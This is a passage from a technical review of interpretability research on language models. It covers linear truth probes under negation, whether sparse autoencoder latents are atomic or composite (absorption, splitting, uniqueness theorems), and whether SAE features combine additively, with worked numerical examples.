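Even a probe that passes a real test on held-out negations might not be detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it might instead detect whether most people believe a statement. Where opinion is settled, negating a statement reverses whether most people believe it, just as it reverses whether it is true. Only statements that are widely believed but false, or true but widely disbelieved, would distinguish the two possibilities.

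### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a different explanation for the failed probes. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in the activations of several models. A general direction $t_G$ tracks truth in both ordinary and negated statements. A polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ tracks truth in ordinary statements but has the opposite sign in negated ones. One can write the activation as

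$$x = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones.

In ordinary statements, $p$ is always 1, so a probe trained on them can't separate the two directions and tends to find their sum, $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, truth lies along $t_G - t_P$. Suppose $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 1.2. Measured from the average, the probe's reading is $1^2 + 1.2^2 = 2.44$ for a true ordinary statement and $1^2 - 1.2^2 = -0.44$ for a true negated one, so the probe classifies the negated statement as false. Its accuracy on negated statements is therefore below chance, even though the model has a direction that tracks truth.

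The second, polarity-sensitive direction can also be interpreted more simply, as tracking whether the statement would be true without "not". For example, "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" is false ($\tau = -1$) and negated ($p = -1$), so $\tau p = 1$, which is the truth value of "Berlin is the capital of Germany". On this reading, the model keeps the truth values of both the whole statement and the part that "not" negates.

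A truth direction therefore requires an interaction, as does a code for who eats whom. If $c$ is the truth value of the statement without "not" (1 for true, −1 for false), and $p$ is −1 when "not" is present and 1 otherwise, then the truth value of the whole statement is the product $cp$. If a model only added a code for $c$ to a code for "not", a linear probe could not read $cp$ from any direction.

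Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on both ordinary and negated statements to separate the two directions. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and about as accurate on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, where a standard probe was 79% accurate. Negated statements no longer tested whether the classifier could handle an unseen combination, but the scenarios and some of the topics and kinds of statement were new to it.

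### Larger models, "and" and "or"

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the negation test on models of increasing ability. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They passed on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. As a control, the researchers tried the probes on a model with random weights, and the probes did little better than chance.

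They counted any AUROC above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, as a pass, which is a low standard. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one.

Bao and colleagues conclude that their probes failed because weaker models represent truth less consistently, not because of the probes themselves. But their probes failed on two of the six topics in Llama-2-13B, and Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in that model. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can miss such a direction. Probes may work better on larger models because those models represent truth more consistently, or only because the general direction is stronger relative to the other direction.

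Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, both ordinary and negated, and tested them on compound statements with "and" and "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. All the probes passed on every topic, though they did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

These passes don't show that the model applies either word correctly. If each part is true half the time, a probe that used only the second part would have an AUROC of 0.83 for both kinds of sentence. A probe that counted the true parts would have a perfect AUROC of 1 for both, even though its output wouldn't depend on whether the sentence says "and" or "or". "A and B" is true only when the count is 2, and "A or B" is true when it is 1 or 2, so within each kind, every true sentence has a higher count than every false one.

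A better test would use sentences with one true part and one false part, and change only the connecting word. "Berlin is in Germany and Madrid is in France" is false, but the same sentence with "or" is true. A direction for truth has to separate these two sentences, which can't be done by counting true parts because each sentence has one.

### Whose truth value is it?

Even a probe that passed every logical test might not show what the model treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his opinions and he doesn't act on them. A probe could likewise extract truth from activations that the model uses in some other way. Ruling this out requires intervening on the activations, as it did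 for the French direction.

The general truth direction may not be a single code. In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether it might combine several more specific features, such as one that tracks truth in most text but reverses in French. The direction would then work on the statements used so far but could fail on French ones. Bürger and colleagues replied that the direction kept working across several large changes of topic and setting, but that they can't rule out such a combination, and that it isn't clear whether elementary features exist at all.

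## Whether sparse autoencoder features are basic parts

If the general truth direction combines several more specific features, a researcher who tests it as a single part is testing the wrong thing. Any test of composition faces this problem because it needs a list of parts. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are candidates for that list, but a latent could itself be a combination. For example, a model might build "blue square" out of "blue" and "square" while the SAE stores it as a single latent.

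Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

### One latent for a blue square

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for one of three colours to a direction for one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents could find all six parts. An SAE with nine latents could instead learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue square".

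The sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations. Suppose the directions for blue and square have length one and are at right angles, and both concepts are present at strength 1. Two separate latents then add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs exactly the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is smaller. Designs that keep only the $k$ largest values also favour combinations, because a "blue square" latent takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

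The nine latents amount to a lookup table. Suppose the SAE learns only eight of the combinations because its training data contains no green triangles. The model represents a green triangle by adding green to triangle, and the resulting activation equals "green circle" plus "red triangle" minus "red circle". But latents can't have negative strengths, so no combination of the eight latents gives the right activation.

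However, SAEs don't always learn combinations. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till argued that the sparsity penalty may lead them to learn common combinations in place of the individual features. A latent for a rare combination reduces the penalty only slightly, and it takes up space in the dictionary. In a toy experiment from *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, an SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four features that occurred independently. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each, so even the most common pairs appeared in only about 1%.

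### Splitting and absorption

Real concepts often don't occur independently. Every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S, and every text about algebra is about mathematics. SAEs handle such hierarchies badly in two ways.

In feature splitting, a single latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. A latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra, geometry and so on. Splitting can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l, and anyone who wants a code for the letter can use both.

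Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent survives but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent represents the general feature in those cases. Chanin and colleagues produced this in their toy experiment just by letting one of the 5% features occur only when the 25% feature was also present. The general latent then fired only when the specific feature was absent. The specific latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions, so one active latent represented two features, as with the blue square.

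Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. When they switched that latent off, the model's score for S fell sharply relative to the other letters. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had encoded it in the latent for "short" instead of the one for S.

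A researcher who treated the main latent as the model's code for an initial S would conclude that the code fails for "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual sparsity penalties favour both problems, and propose a different penalty. Suppose a general concept is present in 100 texts at strength 1, and a specific concept is also present in five of them at strength 1, with the two concepts' directions at right angles. If each concept has its own latent, the strengths add up to 105. If the specific latent absorbs the general concept in those five texts, the total falls to $95 + 5\sqrt{2} \approx 102$, so the standard penalty favours absorption.

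The new penalty treats each latent's strengths across a batch of texts as a vector and adds up the vectors' lengths. In the example, separate latents have lengths of $\sqrt{100}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, totalling about 12.2. With absorption, the lengths are $\sqrt{95}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, totalling about 12.9, so the new penalty favours separate latents. Jin and colleagues apply it only to latents with similar directions, to avoid merging unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstructions worse. The language model was the same throughout, so at least some of the splitting and absorption came from how the SAEs were trained. The new penalty may have its own bias, since Jin and colleagues warn that it could suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar.

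### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one to another. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves a smaller one's reconstructions, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstructions get worse, the smaller SAE already had the latent's information, which is now included twice.

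Some latents in the larger SAEs had no counterpart in the smaller ones, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside latents by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions. It expressed the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE as sums of entries from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These parts were similar to the latents of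 small SAEs trained directly on the model's activations.

This is good evidence that many latents share components, but weaker evidence that the model builds the latents from those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Max Planck was also a famous German physicist, so the model needs something more to tell Einstein from Planck, and the missing 45% may include it. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. The language model was right 73% of the time, and guessing would have been right 20% of the time. But the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing that one part was about science would often have been enough. A stronger test would remove the German component from the model's activations and check whether the model still treats Einstein as a physicist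 but no longer as a German.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a unique and complete list of atomic units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. If they are right, whether "Einstein" counts as a part or a combination depends on the SAE, and a researcher could change the result of a composition test by changing the SAE's size.

### The case for atoms

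Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that there is a fixed set of atomic features and that SAEs of different sizes recover different amounts of it. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms, whose strengths can be worked out from the activation.

They then prove a uniqueness theorem. If the inputs are rich enough, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer directions active at once. A dictionary with fewer directions in total must use at least twice as many at once for some inputs.

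Rich enough means that for every set of $K$ atoms, some inputs activate exactly those atoms, with strengths that vary freely rather than in a few fixed proportions. The coloured shapes don't meet this condition because nothing is both red and blue, and colour and shape always have equal strength. So nine combined latents can describe them more briefly than the six true parts without contradicting the theorem.

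The theorem assumes that the parts recombine freely and concludes that only one efficient list of them exists. Natural text probably doesn't meet such a strict condition, since no text mentions greyhounds without being about dogs. Peng and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist. Its strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt the hypothesis it starts from.

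Their intuition comes from an imaginary vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which uses two words instead of one. Ordinary words for trees and sidewalks are more economical as soon as the two appear separately.

A second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ directions and the right sparsity approximately recovers every atom for which

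$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. In other words, the atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. The theorem also requires that any two atoms sometimes appear apart. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks and more atoms qualify.

The guarantee is weak. If the $n$th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/n^2$, the number of recovered atoms is only guaranteed to grow with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, which is 64 when $m$ is 4,096. But SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations, and Peng and colleagues could test predictions from the principle.

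One prediction is that larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones. They kept about 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 latents. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The directions for "blue" and "blue square" in the example have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so a part could match a combination that contains it.

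They also matched latents by the correlation between their strengths across texts, again with a threshold of 0.7. This measure is better at telling "blue" from "blue square", because if all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the correlation between the two is 0.5, which is below the threshold. By this measure, 60% of the features persisted in one model and 66% in the other, so loose matching of directions probably doesn't explain most of the result.

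Another prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share features that are common in both datasets. Across pairs of five datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, 26 to 59% of the directions had a match. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, at most 15% had a match, and usually close to zero. This is some evidence against the worry that features recur only because every SAE saw the same text.

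### Lost features that return

The theory also predicts that a general feature that splits as an SAE grows should come back as the SAE grows further. Suppose pets are always dogs or cats, and the model has atoms for pet, dog and cat. An SAE with room for only one latent will learn something close to "pet". With room for two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires for all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, including the general one for pet.

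Peng and colleagues found cases like this. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of four longer prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest latent still covered "ah" but fired on only 24 to 39% of the examples for the other three, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of the examples for each longer prefix, and each longer prefix also had its own latent.

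However, Peng and colleagues also let the larger SAEs use up to 128 latents at once, compared with 32 for the smallest. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared. Too low a limit on active latents may therefore be the main cause of splitting. This fits *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which finds that SAEs learn incorrect features if the number of active latents is wrong, and that most SAEs in use have too few.

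Chanin and colleagues were less hopeful, concluding that changing the size or sparsity of SAEs probably wouldn't be enough to eliminate absorption. They tested SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the wider ones had more absorption. Both findings could be right if those SAEs were still in the middle range where general features go missing.

Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search, whereas Chanin and colleagues and Leask and colleagues studied the residual streams of models that generate text. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work, so their results don't yet show that the SAEs in most interpretability research would converge on a stable list of parts.

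Even where the theory holds, it doesn't completely fix the directions of features in a hierarchy. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions for pet and dog, with strengths $p$ and $q$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$pa + qb = (p + \lambda q)\,a + q\,(b - \lambda a)$$

Both sides describe the same activation using two latents that fire on the same texts. But the direction for "dog" is $b$ on the left and $b - \lambda a$ on the right, so adding "dog" to an unrelated activation would give a different result depending on which direction the SAE learned.

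### Are there atoms at all?

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind doubts that concepts divide naturally into simple ones. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". If the world doesn't settle such questions, it is unclear what it would mean for an SAE to answer them correctly.

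Peng and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the atoms in their theory don't have to be simple in this sense. The atoms are whatever gives the most compact description of the activations, and a hierarchy can have atoms at every level. They report latents for food, potatoes and hash browns in their largest SAE. So "dog" and "greyhound" could both be atoms, just as both are words.

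Hierarchies are difficult to find, though. Peng and colleagues looked for them in the correlations between latents' strengths. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a related sign of hierarchy, one latent firing whenever another does, can be misleading. In one SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, even though political parties are not a kind of time.

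Smith, who introduced the coloured shapes example, also thinks a longer list of latents can be a step backwards. Smith compares an SAE that memorises combinations to Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who remembers everything. Funes invents a separate name for every number and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system. In the limit, an SAE could have one latent for each piece of training data, which would explain nothing.

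A deeper objection is that models may not store everything they can do as directions. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, without any internal state that represents the reason. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, but not that a list of directions would completely describe a model.

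In the online discussion of the essay, Smith noted that if true features existed, a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge on them, but knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Peng and colleagues' findings now provide some evidence. In a later review, written before those findings, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith found the idea of atoms more defensible if atoms don't have to be understandable to people, but was still sceptical.

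Even if sparse autoencoder features were stable atoms, that would not show how a model uses them. Smith argues that a feature's meaning depends on its role in the network, which may vary with context.

### A combination held out from training

A more direct test is whether an SAE trained on some combinations of parts can handle a new combination of the same parts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this test on artificial data, where they knew the true parts. The simplest version has three concepts, with at most two active at once. The training data includes concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together. The test data has concepts 1 and 3 together.

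The three directions 120 degrees apart from the discussion of superposition show why this is hard. Concept 1 with concept 2 gives activations in one third of the plane, and concept 2 with concept 3 gives activations in another. The test pair falls in the remaining third. Suppose a linear probe for concept 1 takes the dot product of the activation with a vector at right angles to $d_2$, on the side of $d_1$. Its reading is

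$$\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}(f_1 - f_3)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_3$ are the strengths of concepts 1 and 3. In the training data these two concepts never occur together, so a positive reading always means that concept 1 is present. In the test data, the reading is positive only if concept 1 is stronger than concept 3. The probe is perfect in training and then misses concept 1 in about half of the test cases.

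An SAE's encoder could learn the same shortcut. If concepts 1 and 3 were equally strong, their latents would be zero, even though the activation still has enough information to identify the pair. Someone who knew the three directions, and that at most two concepts were active, could tell that the activation lies between $d_1$ and $d_3$.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger versions with 50 to 10,000 concepts. They trained a simple classifier on each method's output to predict whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5, then tested it on the held-out combinations. SAEs did no better overall than a linear probe on the raw activations. As a control, they gave another method the true directions (an "oracle" dictionary) and had it search for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. This method was about 97% accurate at every size, so the held-out combinations were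 recoverable.

The failure could have come from the encoder, which computes the latents' strengths, or from the directions the SAE had learned. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with the search that had worked for the oracle. The results hardly improved. Since the same search succeeded with the true directions, the main problem was the learned directions, many of which were substantially wrong.

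More training data didn't solve the problem for SAEs, but it helped an older method that alternates between searching for the strengths and adjusting the directions. With 100 concepts, ten of them active at once, that method's score for recovering the true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 out of 1 once it had 1,000 examples. With up to 500 concepts, it was about 92% accurate on the held-out combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. But it also failed to find good directions when there were thousands of concepts, which is closer to the number in a language model.

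The activations in these experiments were constructed as sums of the true directions, so they composed perfectly, but the SAEs still failed. A composition test can therefore fail because of a flaw in the tool rather than in the model. Researchers studying a real model can't run the oracle control, because nobody knows the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on activations from two language models, and on Gemma-2-2B the older method classified texts slightly more accurately than SAEs did (95.8% against 94.6%). But those tests didn't hold out any combinations, because no public benchmark does this for concepts in ordinary text.

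Without the oracle, researchers can at least check whether a failure persists when they change the tool. For example, if a noun's latent stops firing when an adjective is added, the model may no longer represent the noun in the same way, or a latent for the whole phrase may have absorbed it. An SAE with a different size or sparsity might keep the noun and the phrase separate. A linear probe for the noun could also help if its training covers many adjectives. A probe trained on only a few could fail on the new phrase even if the model still represents the noun in the same way.

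## Whether sparse autoencoder features keep their effects in combination

Bolik and colleagues found that when an adjective comes before a noun, typically between 20 and 60% of the noun's latents stop firing, which suggests that SAE features don't combine in the obvious way. But Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) found in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that the effects of active latents on a model's output are close to additive.

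### The union test

Bolik and colleagues call the set of latents that fire on an input its signature. They test the hypothesis that combining two concepts combines their signatures:

$$S(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx S(\text{yellow}) \cup S(\text{shovel})$$

A yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other, so the adjective should add latents without removing any.

They first checked that an SAE can pass such a test. They built artificial activations by adding up known directions that were nearly at right angles to each other, with up to 100 directions in a space of 50 dimensions. Each direction was present in a random 20% of the activations. After training SAEs on this data, they gave the SAEs each direction alone and then each pair added together. They measured recall (the share of expected latents that fired for the pair) and precision (the share of latents firing for the pair that were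 expected). Both were usually between 0.8 and 1. Larger versions, with up to 5,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, gave similar results unless the SAE was much too small.

This was an easy test, because every pair appeared in the SAE's training data. If each direction is present 20% of the time, any given pair occurs in about 4% of the 15 million training activations, or 600,000. SAEs did badly when Barin-Pacela and colleagues held pairs out of training. Ordinary training text combines many adjectives with many nouns, but some combinations, such as "yellow shovel", are probably rare.

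### Adding adjectives to nouns

For real models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains of phrases, each with one noun and up to five compatible adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the same short sentence, so a chain might begin with "This is a shovel" and continue with "This is a yellow shovel". They recorded the signature only at the noun's tokens. The noun comes last in each phrase, so attention can carry information about the adjectives to it.

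The lost-latent rate is the share of latents that fire on the noun alone but not on the noun with $k$ adjectives:

$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

If 50 latents fire on "shovel" and 20 of them are silent in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%.

Across eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, the rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It tended to rise with depth, and in the deeper layers a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents. Each further adjective usually removed fewer than the first.

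The lost-latent rate covers only half of the hypothesis, since it doesn't count what the adjective adds. There is some evidence for the other half. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activates more of the latents associated with adjectives, although some of those latents fire even without the word.

### Looking for the lost latents

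The model may have already used the lost latents in earlier layers. To check this, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE for the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to activations from earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, their main example, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun. The share was lower in early and late layers, so this explains only part of the loss. The check also assumes that a direction means the same thing in an earlier layer as in the layer where the SAE learned it, which may not be true.

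Alternatively, the adjective might suppress some of the noun's latents. The encoder computes a number for each latent, then sets numbers below a threshold to zero. If the adjective pushed the activation away from a latent's direction, that latent's number would be clearly negative before the second step. But for about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier, the number at the noun was close to zero. "Close to zero" includes values just below the threshold, so some of these latents may hardly have changed. If the threshold is 1, a latent that falls from 1.1 to 0.9 counts as lost, just like one that falls from 10 to 0.

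The exception was Mistral-7B, where nearly all such latents had clearly negative numbers. This may be partly because the SAEs for Mistral have a threshold of zero, so an inactive latent can't have a positive number, and because Bolik and colleagues counted anything below −0.1 as negative.

Interference from the added concepts could also push a latent below its threshold. To estimate this effect, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 random latent directions to a noun's activation, scaling their sum to the length of the original activation. In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts of these directions caused losses about as large as the real ones in some layers. But the simulated losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth. They conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause. The simulation isn't much like adding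 an adjective, though, since "yellow" presumably brings in a few related concepts rather than hundreds of random ones.

Absorption by a more specific latent would also produce lost latents, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. The Gemma SAEs use a design called Matryoshka, which reduces absorption, yet the trends in lost latents were much the same as in other SAEs. However, all the Gemma SAEs and none of the others had this design, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from differences between the models. A better reason for doubt is that absorption requires a more specific latent, and few SAEs would have one for yellow shovels.

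### SAEs with a fixed number of active latents

Bolik and colleagues point out that a top-k SAE can't pass the union test, because it always keeps the $k$ largest values. If $k$ is 32 and "yellow" activates six new latents at the noun, six old ones have to stop firing, a loss of 19% however well the model itself combines the two concepts. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small were top-k, so their losses are weak evidence about GPT-2.

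However, a fixed number of active latents only means that the noun must lose as many latents as it gains. To lose half of its 32 latents, it would have to gain 16 new ones, and the limit doesn't explain why a single adjective would add so many.

### How many latents a harmless change removes

The adjective test lacks a control for how many latents a noun loses when something irrelevant changes. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured losses of this kind in 27 SAEs for eight models. They edited 1,000 English prompts without changing their main content, and compared the active latents at the same word before and after. Adding punctuation deactivated 19% of the active latents on average. Adding an unrelated sentence at the start, such as one about an office window before one about concert tickets, deactivated 47%.

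Much of the loss in the adjective test may therefore be a general response to a changed context and have little to do with how adjectives and nouns combine. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, Mei and Ma blocked attention to the unrelated sentence, and the changes in the tracked latents shrank to 5.5% of their original size. Nearly all of the change had come from information that attention carried over from that sentence.

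Some of the losses may be correct. In "This is a shovel", one of the latents on "shovel" might represent "noun straight after an article", and it should stop firing when "yellow" comes in between. This would help explain why the first adjective removes the most latents, since it changes the word before the noun from an article to an adjective, while later ones only replace one adjective with another. The union hypothesis is plausible for latents that represent the shovel but not for those that represent its place in the sentence, and the lost-latent rate counts both.

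Signatures also change when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the sets of latents that two versions of a sentence activate in Gemma-3-27B, measuring overlap as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. The overlap was 0.73 between the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of the same Serbian sentences, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions. If both versions activate equally many latents, then 16% and 33% of the latents active in one version are inactive in the other. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that when a rare latent in a top-k SAE was active on a text, it was also active on a paraphrase only about 69% of the time.

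A few latents are unreliable even on texts very similar to their own examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent. Of 1,347 latents with good labels, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of their new texts. The true share is probably higher, because they had excluded latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Latents in wider SAEs were less reliable on average.

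A fairer version of the adjective test would compare "yellow shovel" with "heavy shovel". "Shovel" is in the same position and follows an adjective in both phrases, so any latents that represent the shovel should fire in both.

### Whether effects on the output add up

Ma and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change which latents contribute to the activation. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

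1. Find the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token. Each contributes its strength times its direction to the activation.
2. Choose a random subset of the 16 to keep, and subtract the contributions of the others. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure one number, such as how much higher it scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one.
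4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
5. Use 256 of the results to estimate a separate effect for each latent, then predict the other 128 by adding up the effects of the latents kept.

Let $g(S)$ be the output when the model keeps the subset $S$. The prediction is a constant plus one effect for each latent in the subset:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is the share of the output's variance that the best prediction of this form leaves unexplained:

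$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}$$

The subscript 1 means the prediction uses only single latents, while SAR₂ also includes a term for each pair. A value of zero means the effects add up exactly.

Ma and colleagues applied the procedure to three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including copying a name, choosing a verb form and recalling a fact. Across these 18 settings, the median residual for a prompt ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. The separate effects therefore explained about 92 to 98% of the variance, even though every subset tested was a held-out combination.

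### A large interaction can leave a small residual

A small residual doesn't mean that the latents hardly interact. Suppose there are only two latents, and the output is 0 with neither, 2 with the first, 3 with the second and 9 with both. The interaction, or second difference, is 4, which is almost half of the joint effect. The mean output is 3.5, so the variance is

$$\frac{(0-3.5)^2 + (2-3.5)^2 + (3-3.5)^2 + (9-3.5)^2}{4} = 11.25$$

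The example for tree reconstruction error used the same four values, and the best additive prediction was off by 1 for each of them. The mean squared error is therefore 1, and SAR₁ is $1/11.25 \approx 0.09$.

The prediction is this accurate because the fit uses all four outputs to estimate the separate effects. The first latent's estimated effect is 4, the average of its effect without the second latent (2, from 0 to 2) and with it (6, from 3 to 9). The second latent's estimated effect is likewise 5. A researcher who had only tested each latent alone would have predicted $2 + 3 = 5$ for the pair, when the actual output is 9.

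SAR₁ therefore measures how well a sum can fit the outputs of many combinations that researchers have already tried. Predictions for a new combination based only on the effects of its parts could be much less accurate than a low SAR₁ suggests.

Residuals can also be low for reasons unrelated to the codes. Small changes to an activation tend to have additive effects whatever they represent, as with weak steering vectors. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. It also tended to be lower in later layers, where the model has fewer nonlinear steps left. For copying a name in Mistral, it fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24.

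### Rotating the directions

To find out whether the SAE's own directions make a difference, Ma and colleagues compared them with other directions in the same subspace. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that have the same total. For three contributions $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$, one such set of mixtures is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 - \delta_3), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3)$$

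The mixtures add up to $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, so keeping all three leaves the activation unchanged. In general, if the columns of a matrix $D$ are the original contributions, the mixtures are the columns of $DQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix whose rows each sum to one. The average squared length of what the researchers remove is also the same for both sets. If the residuals were low only because of the layer, the subspace or the size of the changes, they should be as low for the mixtures as for the originals.

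They did worse in all 18 settings, but the margins varied widely. The table gives the median residuals for five settings and the share of prompts on which the SAE directions had a lower residual than the typical rotation.

| Setting | SAE directions | Rotated directions | Prompts where SAE was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb form | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama, number comparison | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
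| Gemma, copying a name | 0.041 | 0.083 | 98% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral, number comparison | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

The 18 settings use only three SAEs, so they aren't independent results. But the SAE directions also had lower residuals in all 33 comparisons Ma and colleagues made at various depths. This is good evidence that SAE directions are closer than arbitrary mixtures are to the units the model's later layers use.

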